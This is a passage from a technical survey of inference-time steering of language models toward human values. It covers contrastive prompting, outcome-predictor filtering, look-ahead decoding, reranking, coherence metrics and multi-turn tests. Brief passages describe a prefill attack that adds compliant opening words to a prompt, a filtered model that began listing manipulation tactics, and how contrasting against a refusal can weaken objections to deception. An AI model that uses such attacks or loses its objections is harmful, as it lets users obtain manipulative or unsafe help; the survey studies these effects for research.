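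|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| leave | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| check | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| force | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Steering away from coercion nearly eliminates "force" but almost doubles "leave". Steering away from neglect instead suppresses "leave" and keeps the safety advice, but is less effective against "force". Steering away from security is the worst choice here because it suppresses reasonable concern about the stairs and makes abandoning the father the most likely advice.

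The last column shows the result of subtracting the average of the logits under the coercion and neglect prompts. This discourages both failures and keeps most of the safety advice, but it requires another run of the model per token. *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding suits pluralistic alignment poorly because it compares only two sets of logits. Averaging the logits from several negative prompts partly addresses this objection, but someone still has to choose the prompts.

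Studies that steer by other means choose their contrasts differently. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) uses negative sentences meant to express "disagreement and resistance" toward a Schwartz value. For autonomy, this could produce arguments against letting people choose, which is closer to coercion than to neglect. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) contrasts "a daring person" with "a cautious person", although caution is often a virtue.

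Other methods build the contrast without naming an opposite. *Steering Geometry* (2026) uses value-neutral answers as its negative examples. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) contrasts the logits produced with a fictional character's full profile against those produced with a copy that leaves out the immoral traits.

For the care home, a neutral negative prompt would be the adviser prompt without its final sentence about who decides. If that is also the ordinary prompt, an alpha of 1 gives exactly the positive prompt's probabilities, and a higher alpha exaggerates the positive prompt's effect. A neutral prompt doesn't deliberately penalize security, and the safety results suggest that a handwritten opposite would add little. The neutral prompt is probably the better default unless a developer has a specific failure to suppress.

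Swapping the two prompts may not produce an equal and opposite effect. Liscio and colleagues steered conversations with prompts and activations while a simulated user argued for the opposing value. The value the model already favored won in 39 of 48 cases. Activation steering toward security also made all three models' text repetitive, while steering toward self-direction left it fluent. Developers who offer both directions should therefore test each separately.

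### Cultural values without an opposite

Most recent work on Schwartz values and moral foundations steers models through prompts or activations. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) uses only prompts, while *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) changes activations. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) steers toward cultural values by adjusting the logits and needs no negative prompt.

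DISCA answers dilemmas in which a self-driving car must spare one of two groups, A or B. It runs the model under four prompts based on survey data from a country. Three describe the country's young, middle-aged and older people, and one describes the country as a whole. Under each prompt, DISCA measures the gap between the logits for B and A. It then moves the model's answer toward the average gap, makes a small correction and pulls the result toward its earlier answers for the same country.

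Dao-Sy and colleagues compared models' answers with those of people in 20 countries. Steering with two contrasting prompts reduced the distance between the two sets of answers by 10% to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. For Phi-4, the distance fell from 0.454 to 0.346, while a single prompt describing the country's values left it at 0.452. Part of the gain may have little to do with culture, because less extreme answers score better on the distance measure.

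Replacing a country's profile with another country's tests how much the descriptions matter. For Qwen2.5 7B, the swap worsened the distance by at most 0.003, compared with a total gain of about 0.09, so most of the improvement did not depend on which country the prompts described. The effect was larger for the 14-billion-parameter model, at about 0.02.

DISCA also needs a fixed set of options to score. For open-ended writing, it selected one of five finished passages instead of steering each token, and simply averaging the four prompts' scores worked at least as well.

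### When the model misreads its role

Contrasting prompts work only if the model behaves under the negative prompt as a real offender would, but it may produce a caricature instead. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite evidence that describing a person's background shifts a model's moral decisions more than the same background shifts the decisions of real people. A model told to act as an overbearing adviser might favor "lock the door" over the subtler "tell him afterwards". If "tell him afterwards" has a probability of 0.02 under both prompts, the ratio is 1 and the contrast does not discourage it.

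Some models barely respond to such descriptions. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gave models a moral questionnaire under different personas. The personas reliably shifted the answers of models that had passed the attention checks, but not of models that had failed them. If a model does not respond to either prompt, the difference in logits would be mostly noise, and raising alpha would amplify that noise.

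Safety training can cause the reverse problem. A model told to help a family deceive the father might refuse with "I can't recommend that". Subtracting its logits would then penalize the refusal, so the steered model would be less likely to object to the deception.

These failures are easy to miss because no one sees an answer written under the negative prompt. Before steering, a developer should have the model write complete answers under each prompt and ask people who know real cases to judge them. If the answers under the negative prompt are refusals or exaggerated villainy, the prompt needs rewriting. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering activations along one cultural dimension consistently shifted another, which is a reason to check other values too. In the father's case, the developer would check whether answers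 under one prompt mention the stairs and the gas more often than answers under the other, even though both prompts ask for the risks.

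## Filtering tokens by the predicted outcome of the whole text

A decoder can also score each candidate token by how the finished answer is likely to turn out. In the advice about the father, the token "insist" could lead to "insist until he gives in" or to "insist that he see the home before anyone decides", so whether the advice respects him depends on the rest of the answer. An outcome predictor is a model that reads the prompt and the text so far and estimates the probability that the finished text will be acceptable.

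### Learning from finished answers

To train an outcome predictor, a developer has the base model write many answers to many prompts, and a person or another model labels each finished answer as acceptable or not. The developer then trains the predictor to predict this label from every partial version of the answer, so the partial versions need no labels of their own. If 45 of every 100 answers that begin "You should insist" respect the father's wishes, the correct prediction after "insist" is 0.45. The predictor estimates how an answer will turn out if the base model writes the rest unsteered, so it may be wrong for a different model.

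In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained predictors for poetry, topic and formality that judge from a partial text how the whole text will turn out. Each token's base probability is multiplied by the predicted chance that the finished text will be acceptable if that token comes next, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the predictions are exact, Bayes' rule implies that this gives the distribution the base model would have if all its unacceptable texts were removed. Masked decoding lacks this correction. For a value like autonomy, a developer can only estimate the chance of an acceptable text from examples.

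### A soft tilt and a hard filter

Suppose the predictor makes the predictions below for the five words in the care-home example. A soft tilt multiplies each base probability by exp(λ × prediction), where λ is the steering strength, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A hard filter removes every token whose prediction is below a threshold and rescales the rest.

| Token | Base | Prediction | Soft tilt, λ = 3 | Hard filter at 0.5 |
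|---|---|---|---|---|
| respect | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| ask | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| insist | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 |
| trick | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| force | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

The tilt puts "ask" ahead of "respect" because the prediction for "ask" is slightly higher, while the filter keeps them at the base model's odds of six to five. The filter has the larger effect here, raising the average prediction from 0.59 to 0.85 with a KL divergence of 0.60. The tilt raises it to 0.78 with a KL divergence of 0.24. But when every likely token passes the threshold, the filter changes nothing, while the tilt still shifts probability whenever two predictions differ.

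*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a predictor to raise or lower the probability of each possible next token without ruling any out. It also describes a version that samples several candidate blocks of text, scores each and keeps the best, which needs fewer decisions than adjusting every token.

### Why filtering cannot lower expected safety

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) developed the hard filter into a method with guarantees. "Value" in the title comes from "value function", the usual technical term for an outcome predictor. The method targets safety, with each finished answer counted as either safe or unsafe.

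If the predictor is perfect, its prediction for a prefix is the average of its predictions for the possible next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities. When that average is at or above the threshold, the filter removes only tokens with below-average predictions, so the average of the remaining tokens rises or stays the same. When it is below the threshold, every token that passes has an above-average prediction. Filtering the next token therefore cannot lower the chance of a safe answer. Working backward from the end of the text shows that filtering every later token cannot lower it either, provided that at least one token always passes.

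A perfect predictor would give every finished answer a score of exactly 0 (unsafe) or 1 (safe), so any threshold above zero would block every unsafe answer. When a filtered decoder produces an unsafe answer, the cause is an error in the predictor or a shortcut in the program that applies the filter.

The threshold still matters because it determines how early the filter acts. With a threshold of 0.04, the decoder could write "trick" and would then have to find one of the 5% of continuations that end well, which could produce the same kind of strained text as a mask. With a threshold of 0.5, it would avoid the word.

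### A limit on disturbed answers

A filter can also reject a token in an answer that would have turned out fine. Einbinder and colleagues count a safe answer as disturbed if the filter would have rejected any of its tokens. For a prompt that the base model answers safely with probability *p*, and a threshold *c*, they prove:

share of safe answers disturbed ≤ *c* / (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

For a mix of prompts, the second fraction becomes an average over the safe answers. If every prompt gets a safe answer 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.1 disturbs at most 1.2% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11.1%.

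The proof uses the odds that an answer will be unsafe, which start at 1 to 9 when *p* = 0.9. Among answers that end safely, these odds stay the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, shows that the chance of the odds ever reaching *k* times their starting value is at most 1/*k*. For the prediction to fall to 0.1, the odds must rise to 9 to 1, which is 81 times their starting value, so this happens in at most 1 in 81 safe answers. A fall to 0.5 requires only a ninefold rise, so the bound is 1 in 9.

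The bound is weaker for prompts that need more steering. In the care-home example, the base model respects the father's wishes 59% of the time, so a threshold of 0.1 could disturb up to 7.7% of the respectful answers, and a threshold of 0.5 up to 69%. The predictions in the table imply that 21% of the respectful answers begin with "insist", "trick" or "force", so a filter at 0.5 would disturb at least that many at the first word.

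### What fails when the predictor is only an estimate

A trained predictor makes mistakes, and both guarantees then fail. An unsafe continuation can pass because its predicted score is too high, and a safe one can fall below the threshold because its predicted score is too low.

Einbinder and colleagues repair the limit on disturbed answers with held-out data, meaning prompts that they did not use for training:

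1. The base model answers the held-out prompts, and a judge picks out the safe answers.
2. The predictor scores every token of each safe answer, and the program records the lowest prediction in each.
3. The developer chooses α, the share of safe answers that the filter may disturb. (Here α is an error limit, not the steering strength.)
4. The program picks the highest threshold that would have disturbed slightly fewer than that share.

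With 860 safe answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 43rd-lowest of the recorded predictions, so the filter would have disturbed at most 42 answers. The limit then holds on average for new prompts of the same kind, however poor the predictor is. It may not hold for each subject, because a filter could disturb 30% of good answers about elderly parents and still meet an overall limit of 5%.

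This procedure does not restore the safety guarantee. A predictor that gave random numbers could meet the 5% limit without making answers any safer. The safety gains come from better predictors, which allow a higher threshold within the same limit.

Einbinder and colleagues also argue that errors in the predictor often harm a filter less than a tilt, because an error changes the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the care-home example, if every prediction could be off by 0.04, the filter at 0.5 would not change, while the tilt could move up to 6% of the probability. But if the errors could reach 0.06, "insist" could rise to 0.51 and pass. The filter would then move 31% of the probability, and the tilt at most 9%. A filter is therefore least stable on contested words, because their predictions lie near the threshold.

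### How the filter performed

Einbinder and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on prompts from three safety datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). For each dataset, they sampled 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and had Llama 3.1 8B label them. The predictor is a small network that takes the base model's activations as input. On HH-RLHF, its AUROC was at least 0.95 from the first quarter of the answer onward. Its probabilities were less accurate, and predicted safety differed from actual safety by 13 to 16 percentage points on average. A threshold of 0.5 therefore does not reliably mean an even chance of a safe answer, which is another reason to set the threshold from held-out data.

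The program draws one token from the base model and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none does, it falls back on the one with the highest prediction. The table shows results on HH-RLHF, where 84% of the unsteered answers were safe:

| Limit on disturbed safe answers | Safe | Helpful | Identical to unsteered answer | Used the fallback | Tokens per second |
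|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% | 45 |

At the strictest limit, the filter left most answers alone but did not make them measurably safer. The same was true on BeaverTails, where 86.5% of answers were safe with a 5% limit, compared with 86% without steering. Clear safety gains came at limits that allowed the filter to disturb a quarter or more of the safe answers. The guarantee still holds at those limits, but it is much weaker.

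The decline in helpfulness scores is hard to interpret as a drawback, because the judge's instructions define helpfulness as compliance. An answer that explains how to commit a crime counts as helpful and a refusal counts as unhelpful, so some of the decline is desirable in a safety filter.

The comparison methods were ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS. CARDS accepts or rejects tokens at random, with a probability that depends on their predictions. All three methods used the same predictor. The filter's answers stayed closest in meaning to the unsteered ones, and many were identical, whereas the other methods changed every answer. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness as well as the other methods or better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. All four methods ran at similar speeds.

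One experiment compares the filter directly with Controlled Decoding:

| Dataset | Unsteered, safe | Controlled Decoding | Filter | Filter with heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

For the last column, the researchers added random errors to the predictions that were twice as large as the predictions' normal variation within an answer. The filter did better than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons at five noise levels, though many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Controlled Decoding ran at a λ of 0.2, the weakest setting in the study, where no token's multiplier can be more than 1.22 times another's. Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings to match the conditions of one of their theorems, so the table does not show how the filter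 compares with a strong tilt.

The published sample answers include failures as well as successes. Asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the filtered model gave advice on collecting jewelry, which is safe but answers a different question. Asked how to isolate people through emotional manipulation, the base model warned against it, while the filtered model began listing tactics. In three of the six examples, the filtered model's answer was unsafe and the base model's was safe. The examples are not a random sample, but they confirm that the safety guarantee does not hold when the predictor is imperfect.

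The same Llama model labeled the training answers and graded the results, so the predictor may have learned to favor whatever that model rates as safe. The Llama model's labels agreed with the researchers' on 91.4% of 280 answers. Its instructions require it to mark any answer containing a slur as unsafe, even if the answer quotes the slur to condemn it. A filter that learns from these labels can wrongly block such quotations, as a blocklist can.

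### Looking ahead before choosing

A decoder can also write a draft of the future instead of predicting it. Greedy decoding might continue "insist" as "insist until he gives in", and a reward model could then score that longer text. DeAL, which Huang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2025, does this for each of the most likely tokens and then chooses by:

score = log P(text so far) + λ × reward(text so far and its continuation)

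Scoring a full continuation of each candidate token allows the use of a reward model that works poorly on short fragments. But a single continuation can misrepresent a token. The word "insist", for example, might usually lead to bullying and occasionally to good advice, and one continuation would show only one of these outcomes. Generating the continuations is also slow. In a test of writing sentences with required keywords, DeAL extended ten candidates by up to 32 tokens each, which is up to 320 extra tokens for every token it kept.

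For broader aims, Huang and colleagues trained small reward models on human preferences about harmlessness, helpfulness or both. They steered MPT-7B-instruct with these models and had people judge the answers. The first column of results covers purely malicious requests, and the other two come from HH-RLHF.

| Method | Harmless, malicious requests | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
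| Unsteered | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| Reranking for harmlessness | 40% | 47% | 53% |
| DeAL, harmlessness | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| DeAL, helpfulness | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| DeAL, joint reward | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Looking ahead did much better than ranking finished answers, probably because few of the finished candidates were good. Steering only for helpfulness made answers less harmless, and steering only for harmlessness made them less helpful. With equal weights on the two separate reward models, 77% of answers to malicious requests were harmless and 48% of answers to ordinary requests were helpful, both lower than with the joint model. Nearly every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each test used about 30 prompts, so small differences mean little.

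On the smaller model Dolly-v2-3B, reinforcement learning from human feedback made 80% of answers to malicious requests harmless, and adding DeAL raised this to 93% without reducing helpfulness. When an attacker added the opening words of a compliant answer to the prompt, DeAL kept 73% of answers harmless, compared with 20% for a safety prompt.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) adds a weighted reward to the score of each of the top tokens without looking ahead, although its reward model was trained on complete answers. On HH-RLHF, this raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding, as measured by the same reward model used for steering. GPT-4 rated the steered answers as good as or better than greedy ones in 64% of comparisons, but only 54% to 55% against ordinary sampling. Too large a weight reduced coherence and eventually the reward itself. Khanov and colleagues suspect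 that heavy weights favor tokens with an immediate reward over a good complete answer. Outcome predictors and DeAL's continuations address this problem.

### Guiding by a classifier or ranking afterward

Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology applied related methods to the problem Trache studied, matching each user's tolerance for toxic language. Like Trache, both used Llama 3.1 8B and PRISM ratings, and measured how far the output's Perspective scores were from those of an answer the user had preferred.

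*Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026) uses Detoxify to score the top 20 tokens at each step, each in the context of the text so far. The decoder multiplies each category's score by the user's sensitivity to that category and by a strength of 30,000, then subtracts the total from the token's log probability. The large strength offsets tiny scores, so a sensitivity of 0.03 and a score of 0.001 lower the log probability by 0.9. Because Detoxify scores the text already written and doesn't predict how it will continue, it would give a low score to a polite opening that usually leads to an insult.

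Always-on steering reduced the average distance by 21%, from 0.0107 to 0.0085. A selective version penalized only tokens above the toxicity level a user normally accepts. It affected 13% of the prompts and reduced the distance by 34% on those prompts, but by 15% overall. Both versions lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point and cut speed by about half.

The changes partly followed each user's own profile. The median similarity between a user's sensitivities and the reductions across categories was 0.845, compared with 0.765 when Coroi paired users with someone else's profile. Most of the pattern was therefore common to all users. Coroi also trained a model to choose the right strength for each prompt, but it was perfect on its training data and right only 51% to 63% of the time on new users. The toxicity of accepted and rejected answers in PRISM typically differed by only 0.01, so the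 model had little to learn from.

Ranking finished answers, called best-of-N in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), requires no prediction. In *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, Slanina (2026) generated eight answers per prompt and picked the one that best fit the user's profile. This cut the distance from the profile by 23% to 28%, depending on which of four scorers was used. A simple formula based on Detoxify scores did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took about 30 seconds and cost two to three cents per choice.

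| How the formula picked an answer | Average distance |
|---|---|
| One unsteered answer | 0.0198 |
| Random choice from eight | 0.0189 |
| User's own profile | 0.0143 |
| Average user's profile | 0.0135 |
| Best possible choice from eight | 0.0055 |

By this measure, choosing for the average user worked slightly better than choosing for the actual one. The profiles still had some effect, as answers exceeded the user's accepted toxicity in a sensitive category 41.2% of the time with the correct profile and 44.5% with a random user's. But most of the reduction came from a general preference for milder text. When one user asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women, the formula chose a vague answer, although the user had preferred one that engaged directly with the argument.

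A ranker also doesn't account for qualities its score doesn't measure. When asked how many stars are on the American flag, the model sometimes answered 50 and sometimes 51 or 13. None of the answers was toxic, and both Detoxify formulas picked a wrong one. The two large models picked the right number, although Slanina had told them to consider only toxicity.

### Why contested values are harder than safety

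An outcome predictor solves the problem of judging unfinished text, but its prediction is still a proxy for human values. Training one for a value such as autonomy takes thousands of labeled answers, and someone has to write the judge's instructions. Einbinder and colleagues revised their instructions repeatedly even for safety, on which people agree more often than they do about a father who wants to stay in his own house.

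Disagreement among labelers also makes the predictions ambiguous. A prediction of 0.45 for "insist" could mean that 45% of the continuations are clearly respectful, or that 45% of labelers find firm persuasion respectful. Generating more of the answer would resolve the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes the word in both cases, and in the second it imposes the majority's view on everyone.

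To handle several aims, Einbinder and colleagues suggest giving each its own threshold and dividing the permitted share of disturbed answers among them, but they have not tested this. Suppose a second predictor estimates whether the answer will keep the father safe, and gives "respect" 0.40, "ask" 0.60 and "insist" 0.80. With both thresholds at 0.5, only "ask" passes. If the conversation then mentions that he left the gas on, the safety prediction for "ask" might drop to 0.45, and no token would pass both filters. The fallback rule picks the token with the highest prediction, but that is "ask" for autonomy and "insist" for safety, so the developer would have to decide in advance which prediction takes priority.

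## What steering costs in coherence, and how to measure it

Each token that steering changes becomes part of the prefix for the next one. The prefix gradually becomes text that the base model would rarely have generated. A language model predicts best after text similar to its training data, so its predictions become less reliable after this prefix. The corrections can get worse too, because they are computed from the same prefix, whether they come from an expert, a second prompt or an outcome predictor.

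### How small shifts add up

KL divergence is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in probability. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts the steered decoder generates. At 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over a 200-token answer is 10 nats, so a typical answer is about 22,000 times as likely under steering as without it.

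It doesn't take much steering to reach an average of 0.05 nats per token. In the care-home example, the expert and anti-expert moved the first word by 0.34 nats at an alpha of 1. Most tokens, such as "home" after "a care", would hardly move, but one move as large as the first word's in every seven tokens is enough to reach that average.

Changing only the value can take a far smaller shift from the base model. If 59% of the base model's answers respect the father's wishes, keeping only those answers shifts the distribution over whole answers by −log 0.59, or 0.53 nats. If only one answer in a thousand were respectful, the shift would be 6.9 nats. A decoder that shifts the distribution by 10 nats has changed more than it needed to in either case, though the extra change might be harmless rewording. Picking the best of eight answers can't shift it by more than log 8, or 2.1 nats, because it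 makes no text more than eight times as likely.

A modest rise in perplexity can also mean a large drop in the probability of a whole passage. In the detoxification tests by Liu and colleagues, DEXPERTS raised average perplexity from 25.5 to 32.4, or about 0.24 nats per token. Over a 20-token continuation, that increase makes the text about 1/125 as probable under the reference model. GeDi raised perplexity to 60.0, an increase of 0.86 nats per token.

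Tests on short texts can miss most of the loss in coherence. If each token had a 0.5% chance of making the rest of the text incoherent, about 10% of 20-token texts would fail, compared with 63% of 200-token texts. Liu and colleagues generated at most 20 tokens, much less than a family would expect in an answer from an adviser.

### What each measure misses

Repetitive text scores well on perplexity because, once an answer has repeated a phrase a dozen times, the reference model assigns a high probability to the phrase appearing again. A stock refusal also scores well.

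Average perplexity can mislead in the other direction. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to make text positive, its perplexity averaged 142, which they attribute to occasional texts with extremely high scores. A set of 99 texts at 25 and one at 12,000 would average about 145, but its median would be 25. It therefore helps to report the median along with the share of very high scores.

The variety score from those tests, known as distinct n-grams, can be computed for word sequences of any length *n*. A high score can reflect nonsense as well as variety, since random words would score almost perfectly. GeDi's text had more than twice the perplexity of unsteered GPT-2's, yet it scored higher on single words (0.62 against 0.58) and nearly as high on three-word sequences. The choice of *n* also matters, because steering toward positive text with only an anti-expert raised the single-word score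 from 0.58 to 0.65 but lowered the three-word score from 0.84 to 0.78.

Readers can spot broken sentences in a model's output, but they can't see the kinds of text it no longer produces. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed toxic documents from a model's training data. With the strictest filter, the model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. But across the detoxification methods they tested, human ratings of comprehensibility, grammar and consistency differed from the original model's by at most 4%.

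A language model's grade depends on its grading instructions, which may leave out what matters. Liscio and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b score coherence from 0 to 100, using instructions adapted from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). The judge is told to score only the form of an answer, and not to penalize it for being wrong, brief or unhelpful. Advice such as "Book the room and tell him afterwards" could therefore score above 85. Ignoring content makes sense if it is measured separately, but a high coherence score alone doesn't mean that the advice is good.

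Knowledge tests can reveal damage that fluency scores miss. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* steers Llama 2 7B Chat toward Schwartz's values by changing its activations. At least 97% of the steered model's answers to questions about values were fluent, but on four MMLU subjects unrelated to those values, steering lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy recovered to 45.5% with a gate, a classifier that turns steering off when a question doesn't involve values.

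The gate would stay open for the care-home question, so the recovered score doesn't show whether the model would still give correct advice about a gas leak in that conversation. Multiple-choice tests also typically require only a one-letter answer, so small shifts can't add up. A better test would put factual questions inside the family's conversation and require full answers.

Similarity to the unsteered answer is most useful on harmless prompts, where steering should change nothing. On questions about the target value, improvements lower the score just as damage does. The score can also stay high when steering reverses the meaning, since "Book the room without telling him" and "Don't book the room without telling him" differ by one word.

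### What the damage looks like

Repetition is the easiest failure to recognize. In one of Liscio and colleagues' conversations, a simulated user wanted to leave a stable job for more freedom, while activation steering pushed Llama 3.1 70B toward security. The model's answers were readable for four turns, but in the fifth it wrote "Lack of alternatives is lack of lack of financial risks" and then repeated "lack of" over and over.

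Such a loop can still get a high automatic score. The probe that measured values gave the looping answer 0.87, the same score as the first, readable answer. Loops also make a steering method look stable, because repetitive answers get nearly constant scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score moved by only 0.13 to 0.20 per turn where activation steering had collapsed, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the other methods in the same conditions.

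Even a measure of repetition can miss a phrase that loops within one sentence. Liscio and colleagues, for example, count sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn. When activation steering toward security lowered Llama 3.1 70B's coherence from 93 to 79, the share of reused sentences rose only from 2% to 6%. Counting repeated four-word sequences within each answer would help catch these loops. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used that measure and found that one method's repetition rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn.

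A text can also drift off topic while staying grammatical. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, gave several models the start of a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic comments continued it with "in a dress because I'm in my 60s". GeDi's continuation, "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u", was ungrammatical as well. For the father, drifting off topic might mean a fluent paragraph about parking at the care home.

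Evasive answers are harder to detect because they are fluent and often polite. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models playing a character became excessively cautious as conversations about that character went on, but not in conversations with a practical goal. Whether a refusal counts as damage depends on the task. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* counts an increase in refusals of up to 45 percentage points on OffTopicEval as a success, because the assistant was supposed to turn away unrelated requests. The same increase would make a family adviser much less useful. A direct check for evasion is to count how many answers give the family something specific to do.

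### Ten turns with a user who disagrees

Most studies of steering grade one answer at a time. In October 2026, Liscio and colleagues tested whole conversations, with Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B as assistants. They wrote ten scenarios, five that set self-direction against security and five that set universalism against power. Gemma 4 31B simulated the user in each ten-turn conversation.

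They compared four ways of steering the assistant:

- A system prompt asks for the target value.
- An adaptive prompt adds a reminder whenever another model judges that the last answer drifted from the target.
- Contrastive activation addition, called activation steering here, adds a fixed direction to the model's activations.
- A softened version pushes less when the activations already point toward the target.

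The user could favor the value that the steering promoted or the opposite one. For comparison, the researchers steered only the user in some conversations and neither side in others. This gave 19 setups for each combination of model and scenario, or 570 configurations in total, and they ran each one five times.

In 39 of the 48 conflicts between assistant and user, the output followed the value the model already favored, and it made little difference which side was pushing for that value. A service would therefore find it easier to steer these models toward the father's autonomy than toward his safety. When both sides pushed for the same value, steering added little to the user's influence on Qwen and the smaller Llama.

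Early steering effects often faded in later turns. With a system prompt for self-direction and a user who favored security, Qwen's relative score was 2.10 in the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Llama 3.1 70B declined from 1.13 to 0.40 over ten turns, while the 8B model stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Part of Qwen's high first score did not come from steering, because its unsteered conversations also started high and then declined. A fair measurement therefore compares steered and unsteered answers at the same turn.

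Some effects reversed completely. A system prompt moved Llama 3.1 8B toward power for the first few turns, but by the seventh turn the model favored universalism again, even though the user was also pushing for power. The adaptive prompt kept the model favoring power throughout, but it did no better than the ordinary prompt for self-direction and security.

Activation steering held its direction better when it pushed against the model's leaning, but it often damaged the text. This table shows coherence under activation steering when the user favored the same value:

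| Model | Unsteered | Self-direction | Security | Universalism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 84 | 87.7 | 25.0 | 86.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 91.0 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 92.5 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 91.7 |

Each model stayed fluent when steered in one direction but lost coherence in the other. The models' existing preferences don't explain this, since steering toward universalism reduced coherence in both Llama models even though the researchers found that they favored it. When steering toward security, reducing the strength raised coherence to 46.3, 74.1 and 84.2 for the three models, but only delayed the collapse. Prompting kept coherence near the unsteered level throughout, so its failures were harder to see.

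Loops that keep scores constant explain some, but not all, of the apparent persistence of activation steering. For example, when softened steering pushed Llama 3.1 8B toward valuing power, coherence stayed at 93.0 and the value score hardly drifted. These results depend on one simulated user and on imperfect probes.

### Does logit steering last longer?

Liscio and colleagues tested prompts and activations, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with a method that changes the logits. The closest test is in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which covers simple instructions, such as always replying in French, rather than human values.

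Li and colleagues had two copies of Llama 2 70B Chat talk to each other under different system prompts. Within eight rounds, the tested copy followed its own prompt less and began to adopt the other copy's instruction. They also tried classifier-free guidance, a version of the two-prompt method that contrasts running the model with and without the system prompt. An alpha of 1 is ordinary prompting. At higher values, the model followed its prompt very well in the first round, but the improvement didn't last in longer conversations. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better in later rounds.

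Li and colleagues also measured the share of attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens, that went to the system prompt. In the attention head they plotted, that share stayed nearly constant within an answer and dropped sharply between turns. This could explain why guidance faded. Both runs process the same growing conversation and differ only in the system prompt, so as the prompt's influence declines, the difference that alpha multiplies shrinks. Raising alpha over time might compensate, but it would also amplify noise.

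The two contrasting prompts from the care-home example have the same weakness, because both sit at the start of the conversation. A trained expert and anti-expert don't depend on a prompt, so they may last longer. But their context would also include ten turns of the family's arguments, and training on single answers wouldn't prepare them for that. *DIAL* (2026) trains a steering method on single answers and applies it to the activations at every token. The method still scored 0.65 points lower over turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked separately, which is some reason for caution about the trained pair too.

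### Choosing a steering strength

Suppose the advice service tests five values of alpha and gets these invented results:

| Alpha | Respects his wishes | Coherent | Both | Harmless questions answered well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 97% | 57% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| 1 | 80% | 94% | 76% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 82% | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 55% | 48% | 71% |

The value score keeps rising, but the share of answers that are both respectful and coherent peaks at an alpha of 1. Each answer needs to be scored on both, because separate averages don't show whether the respectful answers are the coherent ones. With 100 answers per setting, chance could easily account for the gap between 76% and 70%, so the settings near the peak need more answers.

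The procedure has five steps:

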